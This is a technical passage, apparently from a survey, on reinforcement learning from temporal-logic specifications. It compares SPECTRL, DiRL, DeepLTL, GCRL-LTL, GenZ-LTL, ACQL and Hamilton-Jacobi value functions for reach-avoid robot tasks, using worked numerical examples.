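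The theorem applies to single runs, and the order can change when the learner averages over them. Suppose one policy succeeds with a reward of 1 on 90 per cent of runs and stops at position 4, with a reward of −20, on the rest. Its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. A policy that always finishes half a metre inside O has a higher average, −0.5, even though it never satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues guarantee only for deterministic environments that the best policy stays the same.

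They trained their policies with augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy and needs only one score per run. Most of the common algorithms take a reward at every step. For these, *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) suggests giving the whole shaped reward at the last step and 0 before it, which leaves each run's total unchanged.

### From formula to task graph

SPECTRL trains all of its networks together on one reward per run, which becomes difficult when a task has many stages. Its successor, DiRL, introduced in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), uses the structure of the formula to split up the training. It first turns the formula into a task graph, called an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space. Each edge is a subgoal, with a set of runs that count as safe ways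 to get from one region to the next.

The program builds the graph starting with the innermost parts of the formula. For "achieve b", it creates a start vertex, a vertex for the region where b holds, and an edge between them on which every run counts as safe. For "φ₁; φ₂", it draws edges from the last regions of φ₁'s graph to the first regions of φ₂'s graph. For "φ₁ or φ₂", it merges the start vertices of the two graphs.

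"φ ensuring b" adds no vertices or edges. Instead, it narrows the set of safe runs on every edge of the graph for φ. If Z_e is the set of safe runs on edge e, and Z_b is the set of runs on which b is true in every state, the new set is

$$Z_e \cap Z_b.$$

It also shrinks the regions. If p overlapped O, for example, the robot would have to reach the part of p outside O.

Suppose the robot may visit either q or another region r before it goes to p:

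((achieve q or achieve r); achieve p) ensuring avoid O.

The graph has edges from the start to q and r, and from each of those to p. All four edges carry the clause "avoid O" because they lie inside its scope. Each edge is therefore a small reach-avoid task. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) writes each of these tasks as its own SPECTRL specification.

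Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues use this task on a floor of nine rooms. O is in the room between the start and q, and no direct route leads from r to p. The graph still has an edge from r to p because the program builds the graph from the formula alone. DiRL has to learn through training that this edge is a poor choice.

### Training the edges and choosing a path

DiRL trains an edge policy for a subgoal and then estimates its success probability from test runs. A run succeeds only if it reaches the next region and stays in the safe set on the way. The cost of the edge is

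$$c(e) = -\log P(\text{success on } e).$$

Adding these costs along a path is equivalent to multiplying the success probabilities, so the cheapest path has the highest product. (This product is also a lower bound on the satisfaction probability of the combined policy.)

DiRL searches for the cheapest path in the manner of Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly processes the unprocessed vertex with the lowest known cost from the start. It trains an edge only when the search gets to the vertex where that edge begins. With made-up success probabilities, the search could go as follows:

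| Vertex processed | Cost from start | Edges trained, with success probability and cost |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | to q: 0.8, cost 0.22; to r: 0.95, cost 0.05 |
| r | 0.05 | to p: 0.1, cost 2.30 |
| q | 0.22 | to p: 0.9, cost 0.11 |
| p | 0.33 | none, so the search ends |

DiRL returns the path through q, whose success rates multiply to 0.72, although the first step towards r was easier. If the policy for r had succeeded on only 60 per cent of runs, r's distance from the start would have been 0.51. The search would then have processed q and p before r and never trained the edge from r to p.

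Training the edge policy for q to p also requires starting states. DiRL takes them from successful runs of the earlier policies, at the point where the robot enters q. If the first policy always brings the robot into q on the side next to O, the second policy trains from that side. If the starting states were spread evenly over q, much of its training would start in places where the robot never enters q.

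Like the satisfaction probability, the cost of an edge doesn't distinguish a collision from a late arrival.

The edge policies can learn from a reward of 1 for success, but DiRL's experiments use a shaped reward that pays at each step

$$\text{score of the next region} \;+\; \min(0,\ \text{score of "avoid O"}).$$

The second term is 0 outside O, so the robot gets no extra reward for keeping a wide margin. The term has an effect only if the score is negative inside O. The SPECTRL paper suggests using the plain distance to O, but this would make the term 0 everywhere, so the safety clause would not affect the shaped reward.

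Even with a negative score, the safety clause is now only one term in a sum. One step half a metre inside O lowers the sum by 0.5, and the robot can offset that by being half a metre closer to p for one step. The success estimate still counts the collision as a failure, so the edge gets a high cost. But by then DiRL has finished training the edge's policy, and it won't retrain it because it trains each edge at most once.

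### Where the designer puts the clause

The following two specifications differ only in their brackets:

- (achieve q; achieve p) ensuring avoid O
- (achieve q ensuring avoid O); achieve p

Both produce a graph with an edge from the start to q and another from q to p. In the first, both edges carry the safety clause. In the second, only the edge to q does. Now suppose the robot visits q, drives past p into O, and comes back to p:

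| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Region | none | q | none | none | O | p |

This run scores −0.5 under the first specification and 1 under the second, where the safety clause no longer applies after q. In the task monitor, the sequencing rule stores the result of the first step, min(x_q, x_O), in a separate register, and nothing the robot does afterwards changes it.

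A designer might also want the clause to begin at q, and write

achieve q; (achieve p ensuring avoid O).

This doesn't keep the robot out of O on the way from q to p, although it looks like an instruction to do so. The semicolon lets the run split at any point after the visit to q. In the table above, it can split just before step 5. The first part then contains both the visit to q and the collision, and it still satisfies "achieve q". The second part is a single state, which is in p and outside O, so the run satisfies the specification with a score of 1.

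DiRL treats the clause the same way. On the edge from q to p, a run counts as safe if it ends with a stretch that avoids O, even if that stretch is a single state. More generally, an edge between two steps with different clauses lets the robot obey the first clause and then switch to the second. The shaped reward uses one bit of memory to track whether the first clause has held so far. While it has, the robot receives a penalty only in states that violate both clauses.

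Loosening a safety clause between two steps therefore works in SPECTRL, but tightening it doesn't. One task from Guo and colleagues is to reach magenta while avoiding green and yellow, and then reach blue while avoiding only green. If the regions don't overlap, SPECTRL can express this with one "ensuring" clause for each step. If yellow became forbidden only after magenta, the same translation would let the robot cross yellow on its way to blue, while nested "untils" in LTL would forbid it. If the designer doesn't mind forbidding yellow from the start, the simplest solution is to put the clause forbidding yellow around the whole sequence.

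### When the task is finished

SPECTRL trains on episodes of fixed length and checks the safety clause in every state, including those after p. In DiRL, an infinite run satisfies the specification if any finite prefix does, so entering O after the task is done doesn't affect whether the run satisfies it. The same line of SPECTRL therefore means the same as the always form in a fixed-length episode and the until form on an infinite run.

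In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial with the same title as the thesis, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give a warehouse robot the LTL task "eventually g and always not o". On an infinite run, this formula requires the robot to avoid obstacles forever. They later write a similar task in SPECTRL as "eventually B ensuring not O". Although "ensuring" sounds permanent, this formula requires the robot to avoid obstacles only until it has reached B.

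DiRL's construction records which runs are safe after the last region, but uses this record only to join tasks and to judge finite runs. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024) adds a set of safe runs for each final vertex to the definition of the graph itself. In DiRL, no edge leaves the final vertex, so DiRL trains no policy for what to do there. If the quadcopter is supposed to hover at p without drifting into the building, its owner needs either another controller or a specification with a fixed duration and a method that checks the whole duration.

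### The limits of training edge by edge

DiRL assumes that it can start a training run from any state it has seen before. A simulator can do this, but nobody can put a real quadcopter back in mid-air at the same position and speed. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues suggest running the already trained edge policies from the usual starting state until the robot enters the region where the new training run should begin. If those policies reach that region in one run out of four, each new starting state takes four attempts on average.

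DiRL also follows a single path through the graph, even when the best route depends on where the robot is. Suppose the robot starts on the left or the right side of a room with equal probability. From the left it can reach p safely only through q, and from the right only through r. A policy that chooses its route based on the robot's position can always succeed, while any fixed path succeeds half the time.

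The search also doesn't always find the best fixed path. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that each edge has a fixed weight, but here the weight depends on where the earlier policies enter the region. A path with a slightly higher weight up to q may bring the robot into q at a much better state, but DiRL won't detect this because it trains the next policy only from the states reached by the lower-weight path. The 2025 tutorial acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

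The most serious problem for the safety clause is that the training of an edge policy ignores what happens after its subgoal. Suppose one policy for the first edge reaches q on every run, but arrives too fast to stop before O on 40 per cent of them. Another arrives slowly and reaches q on 95 per cent of runs. If every slow arrival can continue safely to p, the second policy leads to success on 95 per cent of runs and the first on at most 60 per cent. DiRL ranks the first higher because it compares them only on how often they reach q. SPECTRL's reward for the whole run would at least penalise the fast arrivals that end in O.

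Ambadkar and colleagues show a similar failure on a floor of nine rooms. The region halfway to the goal includes a trap, a state from which the robot can't recover. The task graph doesn't show the trap, because other parts of the region have a way to the goal. The first edge policy counts as successful even when it enters the trap, and the second then has to start there. AutoSpec can cut the trap out of the region, but only after runs starting there have failed.

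## Should the safety clause be a penalty, a threshold or a hard constraint?

DiRL's shaped reward let a robot make up for a step inside O by getting closer to p. Other methods for learning a reach-avoid subgoal separate safety from progress to different degrees. Some subtract a penalty for entering O, some check for danger against a threshold after training, and some learn safety as a separate quantity with its own limit.

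### Penalties and early endings

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy that takes a whole sequence of reach-avoid steps as input. The robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing the sequence and −1 for a violation, which also ends the episode.

A penalty like this gives safety more weight, but the learner still trades it against speed. In the earlier example, a shortcut of 2 steps ends in O on one run in five, and a detour of 10 steps always succeeds. With a penalty of 1, the shortcut returns (0.8 − 0.2)γ² and the detour γ¹⁰. The detour has the higher return when γ is above about 0.938, whereas without the penalty γ had to be above 0.9725. A learner with γ = 0.95 therefore switches to the detour, but one with γ = 0.9 still takes the shortcut, which returns 0.486 against 0.349. The penalty would have to exceed about 1.85 for that learner to switch, and a penalty that is too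 large can keep the robot from moving at all, as it did with hand-written rewards.

### Cut-offs on learned values

Qiu, Mao and Zhu, in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, leave safety out of training. Their program, GCRL-LTL, trains one policy to reach whichever region it is given as input. The policy's value function V(s, O) estimates how easily the robot could reach region O from state s. When O is a region the robot must avoid, GCRL-LTL treats a high value as a warning.

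While V(s, O) is below a cut-off such as 0.85, the robot ignores O and heads for q. Once the value passes the cut-off, the program finds the action that leads most directly to O and rules it out. On a grid, the robot then takes the best remaining action for reaching q. In a continuous environment, the program adds a second action that leads away from O. If the formula forbids several regions, the program reacts only to the one with the highest value.

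The distance at which the safety threshold is triggered depends on the discount factor, γ. A region that the robot can reliably reach in k steps has a value of about γᵏ. In ZoneEnv, a simulated floor with coloured regions, γ is 0.998, so a region with a value of 0.85 is about 80 steps away. In LetterWorld, a seven-by-seven grid of letters, γ is 0.94, so a region with the same value is two or three moves away. Qiu and colleagues tried six thresholds in each environment. The best was 0.85 in ZoneEnv, where 95.8 per cent of runs succeeded, and 0.92 in LetterWorld, where 84.5 per cent did. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate in LetterWorld was 78.8 per cent.

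The right cut-off also depends on the formula. In the earlier straight-track example, p runs from 5 to 7 and O begins at 8. If the robot moves 10 centimetres per step and γ = 0.99, a cut-off of 0.7 sets off the alarm 3.5 metres from O, at position 4.5. This does no harm if the subgoal is to reach q. If the subgoal is to reach p, the program blocks the move the robot needs, because it is also the most direct move towards O, and the robot is still half a metre from p. A cut-off of 0.85 lets the robot go as far as 6.4, well inside p, but leaves a fast robot less room to brake.

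A more basic problem is that V(s, O) measures whether the robot could enter O, not whether it is about to. A robot driving safely along the edge of O therefore sets off the alarm. If the policy never learned to reach O from some direction, the value there is low and the alarm does not go off. GCRL-LTL also ignores the forbidden regions when it plans a route through the automaton, which its developers list as a limitation.

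DeepLTL does take them into account, because it follows the sequence with the highest learned value, and that value includes the penalty. It also has a cut-off, but uses it to select which regions to avoid. Once DeepLTL has chosen a route through the automaton, any region that would move the automaton off that route is a candidate for avoidance. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every candidate restricted the policy too much, so DeepLTL avoids a region only if entering it would lower the value by at least the cut-off.

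Suppose the formula is F p ∧ G(r → F w), which sends the robot to p and also to a washing station w after any visit to a muddy region r. Driving through r doesn't break the formula, but makes the task longer. If it lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.5, the robot avoids r with a cut-off of 0.1 and may drive through it with a cut-off of 0.3. On a much longer task, discounting might shrink the two values to 0.07 and 0.05. The proportional loss is the same, but now neither cut-off puts r on the list. (Entering a region that breaks the formula leaves no way to succeed, so such a region should always be on it.)

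### Limits on average cost

Classical constrained reinforcement learning gives each unsafe step a cost and keeps the costs out of the reward. If J_r(π) is the average return of a policy and J_c(π) its average total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) < L,$$

where the designer chooses the limit L. A common way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that multiplies the excess cost:

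$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - L\big).$$

During training, λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. So the program tunes the penalty weight λ, and the designer chooses the limit instead.

A sum of costs is a poor match for G ¬O, however. Suppose one policy enters O on 1 run in 100 and stays there for 50 steps, while another enters O for a single step on 40 runs in 100. With a cost of 1 per step in O and no discounting, their average costs are 0.5 and 0.4. Only the second policy meets a limit of 0.45, even though it violates the safety clause 40 times as often. Assigning a cost only to the first step in O fixes this by making the average cost equal to the violation rate. This suits a designer who can name a tolerable rate, such as one run in 100.

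### The worst moment of a run

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, replace the sum with a maximum. Their method, GenZ-LTL, splits an LTL formula into reach-avoid subgoals and trains one policy for all of them. For each subgoal, a violation function h gives every state a number, which is positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. The worst-case value of a policy π from state s is the highest violation on the run:

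$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

On the track, h could be x − 8. A robot whose farthest position is 5.5 has a worst-case value of −2.5, and one that slides to 8.5 has a value of 0.5. These are the robustness scores of G ¬O with the sign reversed.

The feasible set contains the states from which some policy can stay safe:

$$S_f = \{\, s \mid \text{there is a } \pi \text{ with } V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \,\}.$$

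A state outside O can still be infeasible. Suppose the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. At position 6, a robot moving towards O at 1 metre per second can stop at 6.5. At 3 metres per second it can't stop before 10.5, so its state is infeasible although it is two metres from O. The definition of the feasible set requires only safety, although Guo and colleagues describe the set in terms of reaching a goal safely, so a robot in a locked room with no way to q is in the set.

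For a single subgoal, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \in S_f] \;-\; V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \notin S_f]\Big]$$

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state in S_f. Here V_r is the ordinary discounted value for reaching the target, and the indicator **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Where safety is possible, the policy has to be safe and should then make progress as fast as it can. Where a violation is unavoidable, progress no longer counts and the policy should make the violation as small as possible.

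### From the objective to an update

Nobody knows the feasible set in advance, so GenZ-LTL can't optimise this objective directly. Instead it improves the current policy π_k in small steps. Let w = π(a | s)/π_k(a | s) be the factor by which the new policy changes the probability of an action. The advantage A_r(s, a) says how much more reward the action brings than the current policy does on average, and A_h(s, a) says how much it raises the worst-case violation. Each step solves

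$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[w\,A_r(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)J_h + w\,A_h(s,a)\big] \le 0,$$

where J_h is the largest violation on a run of the current policy. A further condition keeps the new policy close to the old one.

This constraint covers only the average over the states that the robot visits. To enforce it state by state, GenZ-LTL trains another network that gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier λ(s):

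$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(wA_r,\ \mathrm{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_r\big) - \lambda(s)\big((1-\gamma)J_h + wA_h\big)\Big].$$

The "clip" term, from the standard algorithm proximal policy optimisation, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fraction ε at once.

Suppose driving straight on has A_r = 0.3 and A_h = 0.8. The update makes this action more likely if λ(s) is below 0.375 and less likely if λ(s) is above it. Near O, where the constraint fails, λ(s) grows until safety outweighs progress. In an open part of the floor, it can fall to zero. In practice, the hard constraint therefore works through a penalty, with a weight that varies from place to place and that the program adjusts during training. After training, GenZ-LTL also uses the multiplier to choose between subgoals when a formula offers several, picking the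 one with the highest V_r − λV_h.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues use only two values for h, 1 for a violation and −1 otherwise. Clipping the corner of O and driving through its middle both score 1, so the part of the objective that limits unavoidable violations doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers also end each training episode at the first violation, so GenZ-LTL combines the constraint with early termination.

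### A cut-off at zero

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL), by Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, also learns the worst moment of a run, but uses it to rule out single actions. It first finds the automaton states from which success is impossible, such as "violated". For every other automaton state, it collects the conditions that would lead into one of these and negates them to get the safety condition for that stage. In the robot's task, the safety condition is "outside O" until the robot has reached q and then p. After that, the until form has no safety condition, while the always form keeps "outside O".

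Let m be the robustness score of the current safety condition. ACQL learns two values for each action, Q_rew for the expected reward and Q_safe for the lowest m from now on. The robot then takes

$$\arg\max_{a\,:\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) > 0} Q_{\text{rew}}(s,a),$$

which is the most rewarding action among those that look safe. Unlike GCRL-LTL's 0.85, the cut-off of 0 has a fixed meaning, so Manganaris and colleagues use it for every task. The rule has no answer for a state where no action passes, whereas GenZ-LTL's objective at least says what to aim for there.

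To learn Q_safe, the program moves it towards

$$\gamma_c \min\big(m,\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big) + (1-\gamma_c)\,m,$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor γ_c has to approach 1 during training. The reason is easiest to see for a robot that is certain to hit O in three steps:

| Steps before the collision | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score m | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
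| Q_safe with γ_c = 0.9 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| Q_safe with γ_c = 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With γ_c = 0.9, the robot still counts as safe three steps before the collision, whereas with γ_c = 1 the warning is applied to earlier steps in the run without discounting.

To speed up learning of Q_rew, ACQL also includes the current subgoals in the state and relabels failed runs as if the place the robot reached had been its goal. The method covers formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. These include both forms of the robot's task and the endless patrol of q and p, but not F G p. Manganaris and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, Q_safe and Q_rew converge to their optimal values if Q_safe is learned fastest, Q_rew more slowly, and γ_c approaches 1 most slowly.

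They also tested what the minimum contributes by replacing it with a discounted sum of costs and leaving the rest of ACQL unchanged. On tasks with a safety clause, average success fell from 75 to 5 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits. They argue that a sum is harder to learn because the network has to predict how much cost will build up over a long future, when it only needs to predict whether a violation will happen.

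Their comparison with a penalty is harder to interpret. The Logical Options Framework, an earlier method, subtracts 1,000 for each unsafe step. When each of three simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering O, this method succeeded on 0, 15 and 9 per cent of runs, against 100, 95 and 85 per cent for ACQL. The Logical Options Framework succeeded on at least 76 per cent of runs when tasks had two goals and no safety clause. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that the penalty didn't reliably keep the robots out of O. But the success rate doesn't distinguish runs in which a robot entered O from runs in which it stopped moving, so the penalty may have been too large rather than too small.

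### Does the formula require a hard constraint?

Guo and colleagues justify the hard constraint with formulas like ¬O U q. If the robot enters O before reaching q, the formula is permanently false, whatever reward the robot earns later. Reward for progress therefore shouldn't be able to offset a collision.

In a single run, the automaton's "violated" state already prevents a robot from earning anything after a collision. A hard constraint also rules out policies that collide only occasionally. Suppose the only route to the goal q carries a 1 per cent risk of sliding into the obstacle O, and the robot can stand still safely. A strict constraint allows only policies that never take the route, so the robot never reaches q. It then satisfies the formula with probability 0, when taking the route could have given 0.99, so the preference for standing still comes from the constraint rather than the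 formula.

Discounting distorts the choice between speed and safety, which is a stronger reason to use the constraint. A strict constraint excludes the shortcut with the 20 per cent collision risk for any value of γ, without anyone having to calculate a penalty.

A trained network may not apply the constraint that strictly. ACQL limits the average of the lowest safety score. If the shortcut's lowest score is 0.5 on the 80 per cent of runs that succeed and −0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.3, and the shortcut passes. GenZ-LTL's definition doesn't cover how to treat chance, but a network that learns from sampled runs will tend towards an average as well. If h is 1 on runs with a violation and −1 on the rest, the shortcut averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which also meets the limit of 0. The average is 2x − 1, where x is the violation rate, so a limit of 0 allows collisions on up to half of all runs.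 Allowing at most 1 per cent would require a limit of −0.98.

This matters less when the robot's movements are predictable, because each policy then either collides from a given state or doesn't. But estimation errors remain, and the network may classify an infeasible state as feasible in parts of the floor that the robot has rarely visited. GenZ-LTL still broke the safety clause on 3 to 7 per cent of runs on endless tasks in ZoneEnv, with test runs ten times as long as the training episodes.

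That was well below the rates for DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL. In another test, Guo and colleagues always placed the forbidden region between the robot and its target, and GenZ-LTL was again safer than DeepLTL, even without a technique that simplifies its sensor readings. But DeepLTL differs from GenZ-LTL both in using a penalty and in giving the policy a whole sequence of subgoals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint.

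## Can values learned separately for reaching and avoiding be combined?

Suppose a robot has learned one value for reaching p and another for staying out of O. The robustness score of an "and" is the smaller of its two scores, so it is tempting to take the smaller of the two values as well. That rule fails in a corridor of five cells:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | none | O | none | none | p |

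At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and moves never fail. The score g for "in p" is 1 in cell 5 and −1 elsewhere, and the score m for "outside O" is −1 in cell 2 and 1 elsewhere. V[φ](s) is the highest robustness score for φ that any sequence of actions can achieve from state s.

From cell 1, the robot can reach p by driving through O, so V[F p] = 1. It can also avoid O forever by standing still, so V[G ¬O] = 1. The smaller of these values is 1, but the value of doing both, V[F p ∧ G ¬O], is −1 because every run that reaches p goes through O. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a canoeist who can stay put or cross a river, but can't cross without hitting a rock.

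In general,

$$V[F p \wedge G \neg O](s) \;\le\; \min\big(V[F p](s),\; V[G \neg O](s)\big),$$

because the two values on the right may come from different runs, while the one on the left has to come from a single run. The two sides are equal if some run scores at least the right-hand side on both clauses, and otherwise the inequality is strict. From cell 3 they are equal, since driving right to p scores 1 on both. So the rule can look correct over most of a floor and fail only where reaching p conflicts with avoiding O, which is where the safety clause matters most.

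Two targets can conflict in the same way. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, describe a boat drifting down a river towards two islands. It can land on either island, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other.

### Values for the best and worst moments

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a branch of control theory for finding the states from which a system can reach a target or stay out of danger. Its equations compute a value for the combined behaviour directly. In these equations, V⁺(s) is the highest value among the states the robot can reach in one step from s. The value of avoiding O satisfies V = min(m, V⁺), because the robot must be safe now and able to stay safe. The value of ¬O U p satisfies V = min(max(g, V⁺), m), because the robot must be safe now and either already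 be in p or be able to reach it safely.

Learning algorithms use discounted versions, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues published for avoiding in 2019 and Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues for reach-avoid tasks in 2021:

$$B_{\text{avoid}}[V] = (1-\gamma)\,m + \gamma \min(m, V^+),$$

$$B_{\text{reach-avoid}}[V] = (1-\gamma)\min(g, m) + \gamma \min\big(\max(g, V^+),\, m\big).$$

ACQL's update for Q_safe has the same form as the avoid equation. (These equations also require the robot to be outside O at the moment it arrives in p, which the LTL "until" does not. The difference matters only if p and O overlap.)

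Here are three reach-avoid updates in the corridor with γ = 0.9, starting from min(g, m):

| Cell | 1 | 2 (O) | 3 | 4 | 5 (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Update 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Update 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Update 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the first update, cell 4 gets 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and in the second, cell 3 gets 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. In the third, cell 2 has a neighbour worth 0.62, but its own m of −1 caps its value. High values therefore never spread past O to cell 1, and the robot there correctly counts as unable to do the task.

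Discounting distorts these values too. A safe cell k steps from p has the value 2 × 0.9ᵏ − 1, which is negative when k is 7 or more, even though the robot can still reach p. With γ = 0.99 the value stays positive up to 68 steps away, and with γ = 0.999 up to 692. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues raise γ during training in their experiments, from 0.995 to 0.999 or 0.9995.

A robot in cell 1 would drive through O under a summed reward like the earlier one (10 points for p, minus 5 per step in O). If minima and maxima are used instead of sums, the value of cell 1 stays negative no matter how high the score in p is.

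When every run fails, the ranking of failures again depends on how the designer scales the scores. Under F p ∧ G ¬O, driving through O and standing still both score −1, so the robot prefers standing still only if the designer lowers the score inside O, for example to −10.

Without discounting, cells 3, 4 and 5 all have the value 1, so a robot in cell 3 may again wait forever. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with two states in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* and solve it with a timer. Their policy finds the shortest deadline that still allows the best possible score, and picks the best action for the task with that deadline. From cell 3 the deadline is two steps, so the robot would miss it if it waited even once.

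### A stricter target

The reach-avoid equation covers the until form of a single step, so it ignores what happens after the robot arrives. For F p ∧ G ¬O, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues prove that the same equation works with a different target score:

$$\tilde g(s) = \min\big(g(s),\; V[G \neg O](s)\big).$$

Under the new score, being in p counts only if the robot can stay out of O from then on. In the earlier braking example, the robot is at position 6, in the middle of p, and O begins at 8. At 1 metre per second it can stop at 6.5, so the score is min(1, 1.5) = 1. At 3 metres per second it can't stop before 10.5, so the score is min(1, −2.5) = −2.5.

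DiRL did not account for this when it selected an edge policy that reached its region too fast to stop. One test in the dual-objective paper poses the same difficulty, because a simulated F-16 has to fly through a target area and then avoid the wall straight ahead.

The policy still needs some memory, because the best action can change once the agent has reached p. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the highest g and the lowest m so far. They prove that no other information about the past can raise the best achievable score.

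### Rules for longer formulas

Sharpless and colleagues, in their later work on value decomposition, extend this idea to longer formulas. They write v[φ] for a made-up atomic proposition whose score in each state is V[φ], and prove four rules:

| Formula | Its value |
|---|---|
| φ U ψ | the value of φ U v[ψ] |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of V[φ] and V[ψ] |
| X φ | the highest V[φ] that the robot can get to in one step |
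| a ∧ φ, if the robot's actions can't change the score of a | the smaller of the score of a and V[φ] |

Choosing the best actions means taking a maximum. An "or" and the choice of when an "until" ends also take a maximum, and the order of two maxima doesn't matter. An "and" takes a minimum, and the order of a maximum and a minimum does matter, as cell 1 showed. The rule for "and" therefore requires one side to be already determined, like "the robot is in q now".

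These rules are enough for the until form of the robot's task, ¬O U (q ∧ (¬O U p)). The program first computes V[¬O U p]. By the rules for "and" and "until", the whole task is then a single reach-avoid task with the target score

$$\min\big(g_q,\; V[\neg O \;U\; p]\big),$$

where g_q is the score of "in q". The robot heads for the part of q from which it can still get to p safely. The always form has one more layer, because it is equivalent to

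$$\neg O \;U\; \big(q \wedge (\neg O \;U\; (p \wedge G \neg O))\big).$$

Here the innermost value is the value of avoiding O forever. F G p works similarly. Its target is the set of states from which the robot can stay in p forever.

### Two targets in either order

Suppose the robot may visit q and p in either order, so that the task is F q ∧ F p ∧ G ¬O. None of the rules applies directly, because the robot's actions affect every clause. Sharpless and colleagues get around this by rewriting the formula first. The robot has to get to one of the two regions before the other (or to both at once), so the task is to avoid O until it is in one region and can still safely do the rest. The target score becomes

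$$\max\Big(\min\big(g_q,\, V[F p \wedge G \neg O]\big),\; \min\big(g_p,\, V[F q \wedge G \neg O]\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a robot is in a building with no hazards, where a hall leads to both a balcony q and a pit p. The robot can drop from the balcony into the pit but can't leave the pit.

| Place | g_q | g_p | V[F p] | V[F q] | New target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
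| Balcony q | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pit p | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the balcony counts as a target, so the robot goes there first and then drops into the pit. If someone puts up a railing and blocks the way back to the hall, V[F p] on the balcony falls to −1 and no place counts as a target. The hall then correctly gets the value −1, whereas the smaller of the two separate values would still be 1.

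This task needs one avoid value and three reach-avoid values, one for each target alone and one for both together. With N targets, the construction produces a reach-avoid value for every nonempty set of targets, up to 2^N − 1 in total. That is up to 1,023 values for 10 targets and more than a million for 20. If the order of the targets is fixed, N values are enough because the formula is a single chain.

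Sharpless and colleagues call this exponential growth fundamental. They compare it to the travelling salesman problem and point out that automata for such tasks grow in the same way. But they prove no lower bound, so a construction smaller than their 2^N − 1 may be possible. They suggest using only part of the graph as an approximation, but haven't tried it.

### A loop for patrols

The endless patrol G F q ∧ G F p ∧ G ¬O has no last target to start from. Sharpless and colleagues use one value for each target and connect them in a loop. V_q is the value when the robot's next stop is q, and its target is to be in q now with a good V_p at the next step. V_p is defined the same way with q and p exchanged. Because the patrol never ends, it doesn't matter which target comes first.

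In a finite environment, a program can solve the loop by computing the value of making one visit, then of making two in turn, and so on until the values stop changing. Sharpless and colleagues consider this impractical for large environments.

The discounted reach-avoid equation causes a problem of its own here. The target score now contains V_p, so learned values appear both in the part with weight 1 − γ and in the part with weight γ. The weights add up to 1, so the errors need not shrink from one update to the next. The new "reach-avoid-loop" equation keeps learned values out of the 1 − γ part:

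$$B[V_q] = (1-\gamma)\min(g_q, m) + \gamma \min\Big(\max\big(\min(g_q, V_p^+),\, V_q^+\big),\, m\Big).$$

With this change, the updates converge to a single solution. Sharpless and colleagues also state as a theorem that the solution approaches the true value of the patrol as γ approaches 1, but the equation as printed fails this in simple cases. With a single target p and no hazards, V_q and V_p are the same function and the equation reduces to

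$$V = (1-\gamma)\,g + \gamma V^+,$$

which is a discounted average of g. Suppose a robot can only go round a circuit of three cells, one of which is in p. It visits p forever, so the patrol has the value 1. But as γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the average of 1, −1 and −1, which is −⅓.

With two targets, the error can be in the opposite direction. A robot that cannot leave q has V_q = 1 for every γ, although it never reaches p. The counting method gives the right answer in both cases.

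The loop equation may still train a useful patrol policy, since an average favours frequent visits. Sharpless and colleagues observe that discounting favours shorter loops. But a designer can't rely on the sign of this value to tell whether the patrol is possible.

### Training all the values at once

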